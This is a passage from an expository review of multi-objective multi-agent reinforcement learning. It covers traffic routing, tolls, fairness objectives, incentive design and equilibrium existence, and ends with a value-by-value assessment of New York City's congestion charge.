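Kwon and colleagues then trained the four drivers separately on total commute time, inequality, the sum of the two, and carbon emissions, with ten runs for each objective. On every objective except commute time, the drivers trained on it scored best. Drivers trained on time plus inequality had shorter commutes than those trained on time alone, apparently because the inequality term made the best solution easier to find. This is plausible because the even split is best on both measures in this network. Drivers trained on inequality or carbon alone met their goal but had longer commutes.

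The carbon result depends on the invented tree rule, under which the mixed assignment emits nothing. The experiment therefore tested whether sharing could bring drivers to that assignment. With the 4 and 2 kilograms assumed in the table, carbon is lowest when everyone takes the shortcut, which selfish drivers do anyway.

The harder test was a version of Cleanup with seven agents. If the river gets too dirty, apples stop growing altogether. Agents trained to maximise the total reward harvested well, but two or three of them did all the cleaning. Kwon and colleagues wanted a fairer division of labour and used the objective

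$$\sum_i \left(r_i - |r_i - \bar r|\right)$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $\bar r$ is the average. Sharing with this objective produced about as much total reward as the cooperative baseline and far more equality. The equality figures need care, because selfish agents and agents that shared rewards to raise welfare alone were more equal still, but only because nobody harvested much.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the trained agents with unfamiliar partners, such as bots that never clean or that clean only when others do. The agents trained for welfare plus equity earned the highest average reward, even higher than agents trained specifically for those situations. The specifically trained agents should have done at least as well as any others, so their training had probably not finished. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the welfare-plus-equity agents did well because they had learned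 to take turns.

This is a workshop paper, and most of its experiments, including Cleanup, had only three runs. It presents the results as curves without a table of final scores. The proofs about budget balance don't depend on the experiments and are the firmest part of the work. The finding that an equality term improves total reward is more tentative and may hold only where turn-taking is efficient.

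### Making an ethical rule worth following

Some objectives are duties that each agent can meet alone, such as keeping clear of a fire station. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022) examines when a designer can be sure that every agent will learn such a duty. In one example, an agent crossing a pond should stop to rescue a drowning person.

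In their model, each agent has an individual reward $R_0$, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking moral requirements and a bonus $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. The designer trains all agents on

$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

with the same ethical weight $w_e$ for everyone. The aim is a weight at which every equilibrium is *best-ethical*. Each agent then does as well as it can on the ethical reward, given what the others do, and pursues its own goal only within that limit.

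A finite weight on ethics that makes self-interested agents act ethically provably exists if every agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and that also serves its own interests best among the ethical policies. A finite environment has a finite number of fixed policies. For each unethical policy, some weight is high enough to make it unattractive, so the designer can use the highest of these weights. The weighted sum then acts like a strict priority for ethics, but keeps the exchange rate between ethics and self-interest finite.

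Keeping the fire station entrance clear meets the condition, because a driver who stays clear of it avoids the penalty whatever other drivers do. The penalty only has to exceed what one driver could gain by blocking the entrance. Minimising total time doesn't meet the condition, because the best route for one driver depends on the routes the others take. If the other three are all on S-A-E, the fourth helps most by taking S-B-E, and vice versa. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for goals that need coordination. Like difference rewards, the method works only on agents that learn from rewards the designer controls.

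### Changing the rules

The city could also close the shortcut, which restores the even split without requiring the city to know what drivers' time is worth. But drivers would also lose the shortcut at quiet times, when it makes commutes shorter. A toll worth 20 minutes would keep four drivers off it at rush hour and still let two drivers use it at quiet times. The city could instead issue two permits a day and rotate them, which gives the mixed assignment with the same average commute for everyone. It would have to enforce the permits, because a driver without one could save 5 minutes by cheating.

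With more rules to set, there are too many combinations to compare by hand. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023), Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani proposed NOVA, a model that searches these combinations. It treats the rules as variables and the values as objectives. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, looks for a set of Pareto-optimal rules, and the agents vote on which to adopt.

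A test of NOVA used an imaginary tax system with 200 citizens in five wealth groups. The rules set each group's tax rate, its share of the redistributed money, the chance of catching tax evaders and the fine. Given equality and a measure of fairness as objectives, NOVA chose rules that scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness. An earlier method that optimised one value at a time scored 0.95 for equality and 0 for fairness when it aimed for equality, and 0.59 for equality and 0.93 for fairness when it aimed for fairness.

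The comparison is doubtful because NOVA's rules break the limits of its own model. The model caps the chance of catching an evader at 50 per cent, but the chosen rules set it at 92 per cent. The redistribution shares should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 276. The voting is also weaker than it sounds, since each citizen picks at random which rule to care about. With five objectives, the winning rules taxed the poorest group at 71 per cent, although low taxes for that group were one of the objectives. Searching over rules and values separately is a useful idea, but this experiment gives little reason to trust the rules it found.

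### Learning the right incentives

The right incentives depend on how agents respond to them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a central designer to learn incentives while the agents were learning too. In one of their games, two of five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other three can leave and earn 10 each. The designer learned to give two agents slightly more than 1 each, the smallest total incentive that works. A designer using ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed because agents changed their behaviour only after further training, so its reward for giving an incentive came too late.

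Yang and colleagues solved this by calculating how each payment would change the agents' next learning step. The calculation uses the agents' internal parameters, which a city doesn't have for its drivers. The researchers suggest fitting a model to observed behaviour instead.

The designer also set income taxes in a simulated economy to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. In one run that started with agents already trained under zero tax, the designer quickly raised its score by taxing skilled agents until incomes were nearly equal. Productivity then collapsed because those agents worked less, and the designer had to change its tax policy. A city that judged a new toll or tax by its first weeks could make the same mistake. In the runs without such prior training, the learned taxes scored higher than US federal rates on the combined objective because productivity was higher, although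 equality was somewhat lower.

*Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach in multimodal transportation* (Kadem, Ameli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a public authority and a private shared-taxi company learning against each other during a three-hour morning peak, on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Every 20 minutes, the company adjusts its fares to increase its profit and the authority adjusts discounts on public transport. Travellers then choose the way to get to work that takes the least time and money combined.

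The researchers avoided setting weights by training the authority three times, once each on travel costs, vehicle emissions and equity. They measured equity with the Gini index of travellers' gains, so a lower figure means the benefits are more evenly spread. The table compares the results with fixed fares and no discounts.

| Authority's goal | Travel costs | Emissions | Gini index of gains | Net public cost |
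|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (company sets fares freely) | −3% | −11% | 0.67 | – |
| Lower travel costs | −17% | −8% | 0.63 | $6,103 |
| Lower emissions | −13% | −28% | 0.64 | $5,163 |
| Equity | −13% | −26% | 0.55 | $7,827 |

Each authority did best on its own goal. The one that lowered travel costs led to higher emissions than having no authority, while the one that pursued equity came close to the best result on emissions. Kadem and colleagues call the equity policy the best compromise in their test case, but it cost the public the most.

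The net cost is the cost of the discounts minus extra fare revenue and the value of the emissions avoided. It excludes travellers' own savings, some of which are the discounts themselves. Emissions barely affect the net cost because the study prices them at 2.6 cents a kilogram, so even the largest reduction is worth only about $26 over the three hours.

A simpler policy in the same simulation shows how an incentive can fail to achieve its aim. Half-price public transport and shared rides for low-income travellers cut the share of trips involving a private car from 39 to 21 per cent. But many people also switched from buses and trains to shared taxis, and emissions rose slightly, from 1,198 to 1,201 kilograms an hour.

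The learned discounts avoided that in the simulation, where taxi drivers accept every trip they are given and buses never fill up. The discounts also depend on where people with different incomes live, so the authority has to train its program again if that changes.

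## Recognising conflicts in the running system

A city that has introduced a toll or new routing programs can watch its composite score from day to day, but a bad score can have several causes, and the city has to work out which one applies. Drivers may be pursuing their own interests, in which case better incentives would help. Or the routing programs may still be learning, in which case new incentives would only disrupt their learning.

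### A failure by one value and a success by another

Selfish routing puts all four drivers on the shortcut. How bad that is depends on the objective, as the price of anarchy shows.

| What the city minimises | Score at equilibrium | Lowest attainable score | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 320 | 260 (even split) | 1.23 |
| Time plus carbon at 5 minutes per kilogram | 360 | 330 (mixed assignment) | 1.09 |
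| Carbon | 8 | 8 (all on the shortcut) | 1 |

The ratio keeps falling as the weight on carbon increases and reaches 1 at 12.5 minutes per kilogram. Above that rate, the selfish outcome is also the city's preferred outcome.

A planner who looks only at the 1.23 may therefore intervene when no intervention is needed. A toll worth 20 minutes would restore the even split and save an hour of driving, but it would double emissions from 8 to 16 kilograms. If the city values avoiding a kilogram of emissions at more than 7.5 minutes of driving, the toll makes its composite score worse.

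The ratio can also mislead, because it shrinks when the objective includes an amount that nobody can change. If the city adds 40 kilograms for building the cars, the ratio in the middle row drops from 1.09 to 1.06, although the drivers waste as much as before. The ratio is also undefined for inequality, because the lowest attainable value is zero. The difference between the two scores, 30 minutes in the middle row, is worth logging as well because it has neither problem.

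To tell bad incentives from bad learning, the city needs to compare the observed score with the best score and the score when every program takes its own quickest route. Garrido-Merchán argued that only a shortfall beyond the price of anarchy suggests a failure of learning. Suppose four routing programs average 375 minutes over a month on the middle row's objective, 45 more than the best score. Selfish routing accounts for 30 of those minutes, which a toll would address. The other 15 come from programs that haven't found their own quickest routes and need more training.

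### The total improves and a few agents pay for it

Kurtuluş Gemici and colleagues (2018) studied how tolls that reduce the price of anarchy affect inequality. Their paper, *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy*, models travel time as lost income and compares the distribution of wealth before and after a toll. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, tolls increase inequality by any sensible index, including the Gini, whenever everyone travels between the same two points. They also give an algorithm that finds the best tolls for any chosen balance between efficiency and equality.

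The earlier $5 toll shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the two better-paid drivers earn $240 a day and the other two $120, based on an eight-hour day with their time valued at $30 and $15 an hour. Without the toll, everyone loses 80 minutes, which leaves them $200 and $100, a ratio of 2. With the toll, they have $205 and $101.25, a ratio of 2.02. Everyone gains, so checking only for losers would miss the wider gap. The city can reverse this by redistributing the revenue. Sharing it equally among all four brings the ratio back to 2, and giving it to the lower-paid pair lowers it to 1.93.

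Systems without tolls can concentrate costs too. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, studied agents that coordinate without a central controller, such as households that shift their electricity use to avoid a blackout. Each agent has a few possible plans, and each plan has a discomfort score. The agents choose plans to minimise

$$\gamma G + \beta L + \alpha U$$

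where $G$ is the system's inefficiency (here, how unevenly demand is spread), $L$ is average discomfort and $U$ is the standard deviation of discomfort across agents. The three weights add up to 1.

Measuring $U$ seems to require a list of everyone's discomfort. In fact two running totals are enough, the sum of the scores, $k$, and the sum of their squares, $K$:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{K}{N} - \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2}$$

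For the four commutes in the mixed assignment, $k$ is 270 and $K$ is 18,450, which gives an unfairness of 7.5 minutes. The agents form a tree, and each passes its totals to the agent above it, so tracking unfairness adds almost nothing to the messages they already send.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this with 1,000 agents on each of three datasets: synthetic data, simulated electricity use in the Pacific Northwest, and trips on Hubway, a bike-sharing scheme that was in Boston (the paper places it in Paris). When efficiency and fairness had equal weight and comfort had none, all three measures levelled off within 35 rounds of messages. Unfairness fell sharply on the electricity data but hardly changed on the other two datasets.

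They then tried 5,151 combinations of weights on each dataset. On the bicycle data, only 17 solutions were Pareto-optimal, and most lay close together, which left little room for trade-offs. The electricity frontier stretched mainly along the unfairness axis, so a planner could change fairness a great deal with much smaller changes in the other two measures. On the synthetic data, the frontier spread across both unfairness and inefficiency.

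The paper is inconsistent about the bicycle data. In its results, discomfort is evenly spread from the start, but in its conclusion the same data is a prominent case of a few agents bearing a disproportionate burden. The electricity result also needs checking because of how the researchers scored discomfort. A household that keeps its usual schedule scores 0, and one that accepts any alternative scores between 0.93 and 0.99. The standard deviation is therefore close to zero both when every household keeps its schedule and when none does. A fall in $U$ could be levelling down, so the city should read it alongside average discomfort.

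Averages over agents also hide which agents are worse off. In Cleanup, the totals looked good even though two or three agents did all the cleaning. Logging results for each agent shows whether the same ones lose every day. If a fair daily draw decided which two of the four drivers got the slow routes, it would pick the same pair ten days running about once in ten million tries. A city that sees this pattern can rule out bad luck and should check how the system assigns routes. Rotating the routes would help here, but rotation can't help if the same people lose because they live on the wrong side of a river.

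### Behaviour never settles

Drivers who keep changing routes may still be learning, or they may be reacting to real changes in traffic. Less obviously, there may be no equilibrium.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof relies on each player valuing a random mixture at the average value of its parts. An agent with several objectives may not do this. Under the scalarised expected return criterion, it averages its results, for example over a month, and then applies a utility function. If that function is nonlinear, a mixture can be worth more or less than the average of its parts.

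Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, gave a small example. Two agents each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same two amounts, $x$ and $y$:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1: middle | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Agent 1: right | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

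Agent 1's utility function, $x^2 + y^2$, is highest when one amount is large and the other small, while Agent 2's, $xy$, is highest when the two amounts are equal.

Each step to the right, by either agent, turns one unit of $x$ into one unit of $y$. Suppose both agents care about their average amounts of $x$ and $y$ over many rounds. Whatever agent 1 does, agent 2 can adjust its own mix of actions so that $x$ and $y$ both average 2, and it will always want to. This gives agent 1 a utility of only 8, but agent 1 can always get at least 10 by going left every time or right every time. One agent therefore always has a reason to change, so there is no equilibrium.

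If the agents instead score each round and then average the scores, there is an equilibrium in which agent 2 always plays the middle and agent 1 tosses a coin between left and right, which gives them average utilities of 10 and 3. The two cases have the same payoffs and utility functions and differ only in whether scoring or averaging comes first.

Röpke (2026) shows in the doctoral dissertation *Thinking in Trade-Offs* that an equilibrium always exists if every utility function is continuous and *quasiconcave*, meaning that an average of two results is never worse than the worse of the two. Agent 2's utility function, which favours balance, meets this condition, but Agent 1's does not, because the results (3, 1) and (1, 3) are each worth 10 and their average, (2, 2), is worth 8.

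Röpke also proved that a different kind of equilibrium exists for any continuous utility functions if agents may randomise once and then stick to the result. In the game above, agent 1 could toss a coin at the start of the month to decide whether to go left or right all month. With agent 2 in the middle, the expected utilities are again 10 and 3, and neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone. Röpke suggests that this suits agents that must commit to a strategy in advance, such as bidders who give instructions to an automated auction.

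A coordinator can have a similar effect. Rădulescu and colleagues considered one that draws a recommendation for each agent from known odds. They found recommendations for this game that both agents would follow if the coordinator draws only once and the agents judge their results under that draw. No such recommendations exist if the coordinator draws again every round and the agents care about their average result across all the draws. So a city that uses route recommendations to calm its traffic may need to keep each recommendation in place for as long as drivers take to judge their commutes.

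*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) had already reported that the two orders of averaging can have completely different equilibria, even when equilibria exist under both. In Röpke's example, two agents who again share the same amounts, and now also have the same utility function, each choose A or B. If they score each round, the only equilibrium is for both to play A every time, for a utility of 0.1. If they score their averages, that is no longer an equilibrium. One agent can always play A while the other plays it 55 per cent of the time, which gives both about 0.30. An analyst who simulates drivers with the wrong order of averaging could predict a traffic pattern that never appears.

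None of this can happen if every agent's utility is a weighted sum, because the two orders agree and Nash's theorem applies. If the utilities are nonlinear, the city can stop all learning in a simulation and calculate how much each agent could gain by changing its own behaviour. If no agent could gain, the agents have settled, and any remaining changes in behaviour come from exploration or changing traffic. If some agent could gain, the analyst should try to solve a small version of the game directly. If that game has an equilibrium, the learning rule is failing to reach it, as in Kwon and colleagues' zero-sum game, where the players circled the equilibrium. If it has none, more training won't help, and the designer has to change how often agents choose or how they score their results.

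### Every junction does well alone and the network does badly

Learning agents also disturb one another. A traffic light that learns to release cars sooner changes the traffic at the next junction, so the light there must learn again. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*.

Koohy, Stein and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tested how much the choice of reward matters in this situation. They simulated part of Ingolstadt in Germany with traffic calibrated to real demand and gave each junction its own learning program. They compared 11 rewards with MOVA, a commercial system common in the UK that the paper counts as a twelfth reward. The 11 rewards used speed, waiting time, queue length or *pressure*, the difference in traffic density between the roads into a junction and the roads out of it. They ran each one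 20 times.

At normal traffic levels, seven of the 11 rewards beat MOVA on waiting time. The two based on average speed and the two based on pressure did not. An earlier comparison at a single junction, however, had found that rewarding speed reduced waiting, so the ranking of rewards at one junction is a poor guide to their ranking in a network.

Koohy and colleagues suspect non-stationarity but didn't test for it directly. Their explanation is plausible for speed rewards. Suppose one car is standing at a quiet junction when a light upstream releases three cars at 50 kilometres an hour. The junction's average speed jumps from 0 to 37.5, and its program receives a reward for something the neighbouring junction did. For pressure rewards, they suggest that the street layout partly explains the problem, since researchers had developed those rewards mostly on grids and main roads.

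Koohy and colleagues' simulation leaves out cars that haven't arrived by the end, so a controller that leaves drivers stuck can look better than one that gets them home late. The same problem applies to any traffic log. Suppose one controller gets all 100 cars home in an average of 12 minutes, while another gets 80 home in an average of 10 and leaves 20 stuck for an hour. The output shows 10 minutes for the second controller, but the average over all 100 cars is at least 20. For this reason, Koohy and colleagues increased traffic by no more than 50 per cent when they tested heavier traffic. They conclude that rewards based on waiting time made traffic most predictable for neighbouring junctions and let more vehicles through.

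To find the cause in a real network, the city can let one junction learn in simulation while its neighbours keep fixed timings. If the junction does well alone but its reward falls once the neighbours also learn, the agents are interfering with one another. Training them in turn, or giving each some information about its neighbours, may help. If every junction's reward rises while total travel time gets worse, learning has worked but the rewards are wrong. Each junction is probably passing its queue to the next one, and the designer needs a reward that also counts delay at other junctions, such as a difference reward.

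### Agents make a trade-off the designer didn't expect

Suppose the city believes that all four drivers value their time at $24 an hour. It wants the even split, which requires a toll worth more than 15 minutes, so it charges $7, or 17.5 minutes at that rate. But two of the drivers actually value their time at $30 an hour, so the toll is worth only 14 minutes to them. The network can then settle into the mixed assignment, with two cars on a road that should be empty.

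The city can find the mistake without asking anyone about their pay. If it raises the toll to $8 and both drivers leave the shortcut, they value the 15 minutes at between $7 and $8, or $28 to $32 an hour. If they stay on the shortcut no matter how high the toll is, they may not know about the toll, or an employer may be paying it.

Differences like these also make it harder for agents to learn about one another. *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each put private weights on several objectives, and looks for an equilibrium in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the others' weights. The paper states that this concept doesn't apply if agents know only that the others' weights are random and uniformly distributed. It also states that an equilibrium exists if agents can observe the weights, or if each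 agent's weights depend on its situation in a regular way, as when a traveller who is running late cares more about speed than cost.

The claim of inapplicability is surprising because the standard theory of games with private information, which also goes back to Harsanyi, assumes that players know the distribution of one another's types but not the types themselves. Li and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that hidden weights cause problems. The experiments compared several methods in nine simulated tasks, such as escorting a target or carrying a load together, where each agent's weights depended on what it observed.

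| Average utility per agent | Each agent sees only its own weights | Every agent sees all weights | Shared model of weights during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 161.0 | 255.9 | 528.1 |
| Escort | 290.0 | 569.9 | 613.8 |
| Spread | −130.7 | −128.3 | −53.8 |

Letting agents see everyone's weights raised average utility in all nine tasks, though the gain in Spread was negligible. The proposed method achieved the highest average utility in all nine, and came first in six on a standard measure of the range of good trade-offs a method finds. During training, one shared network receives every agent's observations, actions and weights and learns how they affect one another. After training, each agent acts alone, without seeing the others' weights.

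That is encouraging for fleets, whose owners can read every program's weights during training. But drivers who profit from hiding their weights would have to reveal them. The weights in these experiments also followed a fixed linear formula, and people's preferences are probably less regular.

*Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets agents decide whether to share. Each agent has its own policy and aims at its own reward (egoism). A *federation* maintains two common policies, one for the average reward of all agents (utilitarianism) and one for small differences between them (egalitarianism). The designer sets how strongly agents are drawn towards these common policies, and only agents that join contribute to them. In a second version, agents exchange information in small local groups and can share the direction of their learning instead of their policies, which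 reveals less about them.

Dong and colleagues report that their methods beat several others on average reward and equality, and that agents who opted out earned less, which would make voluntary cooperation stable. But in three of their test scenarios, purely selfish learners matched the federation on total reward, so those scenarios contain little conflict between individual and collective interests. Their equality measure compares rewards at every step, so it would penalise agents for taking turns.

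### Only some agents cooperate

Suppose some drivers on the four-driver roads use a program that minimises everyone's total time, while the rest act in their own interest and always take the shortcut. The drivers who opt out of the program do better than those who cooperate.

| Cooperating drivers | Their commutes (minutes) | Selfish drivers' commutes (minutes) | Total minutes | Total kg of CO2 |
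|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 320 | 8 |
| 1 | 85 | 70, 70, 70 | 295 | 10 |
| 2 | 75, 75 | 60, 60 | 270 | 12 |
| 3 | 75, 75, 65 | 50 | 265 | 14 |
| 4 | 65, 65, 65, 65 | – | 260 | 16 |

Two cooperators recover 50 of the 60 wasted minutes, and both are better off than when nobody cooperated. But the selfish drivers gain four times as much, and either cooperator could cut their own trip from 75 minutes to 70 by no longer cooperating. The warning sign is that the total travel time is good but the people who follow the city's advice have the longest commutes. If they notice, they may stop following it, and the total may soon get worse.

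The share of drivers that a manager must control to minimise total travel time depends on the road network. In *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents*, Guni Sharon and colleagues (2018) calculated the smallest sufficient share for several large, realistic networks and found that it ranged from 13 to 54 per cent. The four-driver network needs 100 per cent, because the even split leaves the shortcut empty and even a single selfish driver would take it. Partial control is enough only when the best traffic pattern can accommodate all the selfish drivers on their quickest routes.

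A planner might mistake partial cooperation for a badly designed routing program, since both leave the total above its minimum of 260. The planner can tell them apart by simulating the network with every driver using the program. If the simulated total falls to 260, the program works, and the excess in the real network comes from drivers who don't use it. The city can then recruit more drivers, compensate the ones it has or switch to a toll, which applies to everyone. If the simulated total stays above 260, the program needs improvement.

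### Changing the weights to find the fault

Most of these tests require a city to log each measure separately, not just the composite score, for each agent and each day, along with the weights in force at the time. With these records, the city can adjust one weight in simulation and see which measures change.

There is a simple rule for what should happen. If a system really does minimise $T + wC$, raising $w$ can never increase carbon. Suppose outcome 1 is best at weight $w_1$ and outcome 2 is best at a higher weight $w_2$. Then

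$$T_1 + w_1C_1 \le T_2 + w_1C_2 \qquad T_2 + w_2C_2 \le T_1 + w_2C_1$$

Adding the two inequalities and simplifying gives $(w_2 - w_1)(C_2 - C_1) \le 0$, so $C_2$ can't be larger than $C_1$. On the four-driver roads, raising the weight from 2 to 6 minutes per kilogram should cut emissions from 16 kilograms to 12. If emissions rise instead, the program hasn't found the best outcome for at least one of the weights. If emissions stay at 8 kilograms at both weights, the drivers are taking the shortcut whatever the objective, and the city has an incentive problem.

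Sometimes changing the weights has no visible effect because the measures have very different scales. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, inefficiency was numerically so much larger than discomfort or unfairness that it dominated the sum until its weight was almost zero. They controlled the trade-off best by varying the weights between 0.9 and 1. A designer who tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 might have concluded that the values did not conflict.

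| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure is good and another is bad | Agents' own aims favour one value | Compare the best, equilibrium and observed scores on each measure | Agree on the weights before changing incentives |
| The total improves but some agents do much worse | The objective ignores distribution | Log results by agent and check whether the same ones lose every day | Rotate burdens, refund tolls or add an inequality measure |
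| Behaviour never settles | Learning is incomplete, or no equilibrium exists | Stop learning and calculate what each agent could gain by changing alone | Change the learning rule, or hold each agent's plan fixed for longer |
| Junctions do well alone but the network does badly | Agents disturb one another or pass on their queues | Let one junction learn while the others stay fixed, and count unfinished trips | Share information between neighbours or use difference rewards |
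| Agents respond unexpectedly to a toll | Their trade-offs differ from the designer's estimate | Move the toll in small steps and record who switches | Set the toll for the range of values found |
| Cooperating agents have the worst results | Others benefit without taking part | Simulate full cooperation | Compensate cooperators or use a rule that binds everyone |
| Changing a weight has no effect | Agents ignore the objective, or one measure dominates the sum | Try a finer range of weights, especially near 0 and 1 | Fix the incentives or rescale the measures |
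| A measure gets worse as its weight rises | The program hasn't found the best outcome | Train again from several starting points | Train for longer or use a better search method |

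## Checking a real scheme value by value: New York's congestion charge

New York City has charged drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since 5 January 2025, the first such charge in a US city. Most cars pay $9 a day to use the streets south of and including 60th Street, while the highways along the two rivers remain free. Several teams of researchers have measured what happened to traffic, carbon emissions, air quality and different groups of residents.

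### What the charge was meant to do

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, collects the charge under the state's Traffic Mobility Act. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the charge's two purposes as reducing congestion and raising more money for public transport. A private tracking site, *Congestion Relief Zone Average Traffic Speed and Volume* (2025), lists the traffic targets as cutting congestion by 10 per cent and the distance driven by 5 per cent.

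Revenue is a limit because the Act requires the charge to bring in enough, after costs, to fund $15 billion of the MTA's building projects. Local air pollution is a second limit. The federal environmental review predicted no significant change in air quality but identified several neighbourhoods beside highways where diverted trucks might add to the traffic. The responsible agencies promised to monitor pollution there. Mass Transit's *NYC Health Department releases Congestion Relief Zone air quality study results* quotes the city's transport commissioner, who put spending on air quality and public health at over $120 million.

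The toll's schedule reflects both congestion and revenue. Car drivers pay the full $9 from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends, and $2.25 at other times. A toll meant only to relieve congestion could fall to zero at 3 a.m., but it would raise less money. The MTA's board had approved $15, but Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the plan in June 2024 and revived it in November at $9. The toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

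Two concessions address inequity. Drivers on low incomes pay half price after their first ten trips in a month (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*). A driver who qualifies and enters the zone on 20 days pays $135 instead of $180, but one who enters on ten days or fewer saves nothing. Residents of the zone who earn less than $60,000 a year can also claim their tolls back as a state tax credit. Both concessions reduce revenue, so the $15 billion requirement limits how generous they can be.

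By the end of October 2025, the charge had raised $468 million after operating costs, and the MTA expected more than $500 million in the first year, as planned. This doesn't yet show that the charge can fund $15 billion. A yearly income of $500 million is 3.3 per cent of that sum, which might not cover the interest if the MTA borrowed the full $15 billion at once. Raising the full amount probably depends on borrowing in stages and on the later toll increases.

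### Time

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the charge's effect on traffic. It uses anonymised trip data from Google Maps, which record speeds on short stretches of road and travel times between neighbourhoods.

A simple comparison of speeds before and after the toll would mislead. In the first two months, average weekday speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, but traffic in most other cities also moved faster in January and February than in the autumn. The researchers therefore used a *synthetic control*. They worked out how New York's speeds had moved with those of other large US cities before the toll, then used the later speeds in those cities to predict New York's speeds without it. The gap between the prediction and the actual speeds is the estimated effect. (The method can't separate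 the toll from anything else that changed only in New York at the same time.)

By this method, the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, perhaps because some drivers came back once they learned the roads were faster. The toll also made travel more reliable by reducing the most extreme delays.

Economists had disagreed about whether drivers avoiding the toll would clog the roads outside the zone. To find out, the researchers calculated what share of drivers on each road also drove through the zone on the same trip. Speeds rose most on the roads with the highest shares, such as the approaches to the tunnels, and the researchers found little sign of slowdowns elsewhere.

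| Change in speed | First version (data to February 2025) | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Roads in the zone | +15% | +11% |
| Outside roads where at least 80% of drivers also use the zone | +16% | +6.4% |
| Outside roads where under 20% do | +4% | +1% to +1.5% (highways and main roads) |
| Trips into the zone | +8% | +3.7% |
| Trips within the zone | +8% | +4% |
| Trips out of the zone | +3% | +6.2% |
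| Trips entirely outside the zone | +1% | +0.4% to +1.9% |

Most of the early estimates shrank as more data came in. For drivers heading into the zone, who pay the toll, the estimated increase in speed fell by more than half, to 3.7 per cent. Their average trip took 36 minutes before the toll, so the increase saves them about 1.3 minutes.

The charge also sped up ambulances, which was not one of its stated aims. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares emergency calls on either side of 60th Street and estimates that the toll cut ambulance crews' total travel times by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent.

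### Why other counts are smaller

The MTA reports that speeds in the zone and on the toll-free highways beside it rose by only 4.6 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Taxi records show smaller gains. Audacy's *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll* reports a 1.4 per cent increase for taxi trips that start or end in the zone. Slides published by the US Transportation Research Board (TRB) show that the average speed of taxi trips entirely within the zone rose from 8.45 to 8.50 miles an hour.

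These counts compare one year with the year before, and traffic had already been getting slower. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* calculates from 200 million taxi and Uber trips that speeds in the zone fell by about 5 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If speeds would have fallen by another 5 per cent in 2025 without the toll, the MTA's 4.6 per cent rise means that traffic moved about 10 per cent faster than it otherwise would have, which is close to Cook and colleagues' estimate for roads in the zone. The same adjustment raises the small gain for taxi trips inside the zone to about 6 per cent, compared with Cook and colleagues' 4 per cent for all trips there. The figures therefore agree more closely than they seem to, as long as the decline would have continued.

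The measured fall in traffic also depends on the baseline. The MTA calculated its figure of 11 per cent fewer vehicles by comparing toll-camera data with October weekday counts from 2022 and 2023, adjusted for season and weekends. Audacy reports that the Regional Plan Association, a nonprofit, found a fall of only 3.1 per cent in the tunnels that already had tolls. Drivers there get a credit towards the new charge, so they had less reason to change their habits. An overall fall of 11 per cent is plausible, since *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) cites double-digit reductions in London, Stockholm, Milan and Singapore, but it is less certain than the official figure suggests.

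It is also uncertain whether the scheme met its target of cutting distance driven by 5 per cent. The MTA reports a fall of 7.1 per cent, but that is the average of estimates from two commercial models. One estimate is about 4 per cent, which would miss the target, and the other is more than 10 per cent.

### Greenhouse gases

No network of sensors measures greenhouse gases street by street, so the estimates come from models. The MTA estimates that vehicle emissions inside the zone were 6.1 per cent lower in January to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. This estimate comes from the same two models, which give falls of 3.0 and 9.2 per cent.

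The MTA lists distance driven, the mix of vehicles and the carbon content of fuel as inputs, but not how smoothly traffic flows. Cook and colleagues estimated in the first version of their paper that steadier traffic cut carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2 to 3 per cent in the zone. If the MTA's models leave this out, the true fall in emissions could be slightly larger. The best available estimate is a fall of about 6 per cent, with a range of roughly 3 to 9 per cent.

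The two models imply that the zone emitted 9,900 to 25,800 fewer tonnes over nine months. At the pre-2025 federal price of $190 a tonne, that reduction is worth $1.9 million to $4.9 million. Changes in emissions outside the zone would raise or lower this figure.

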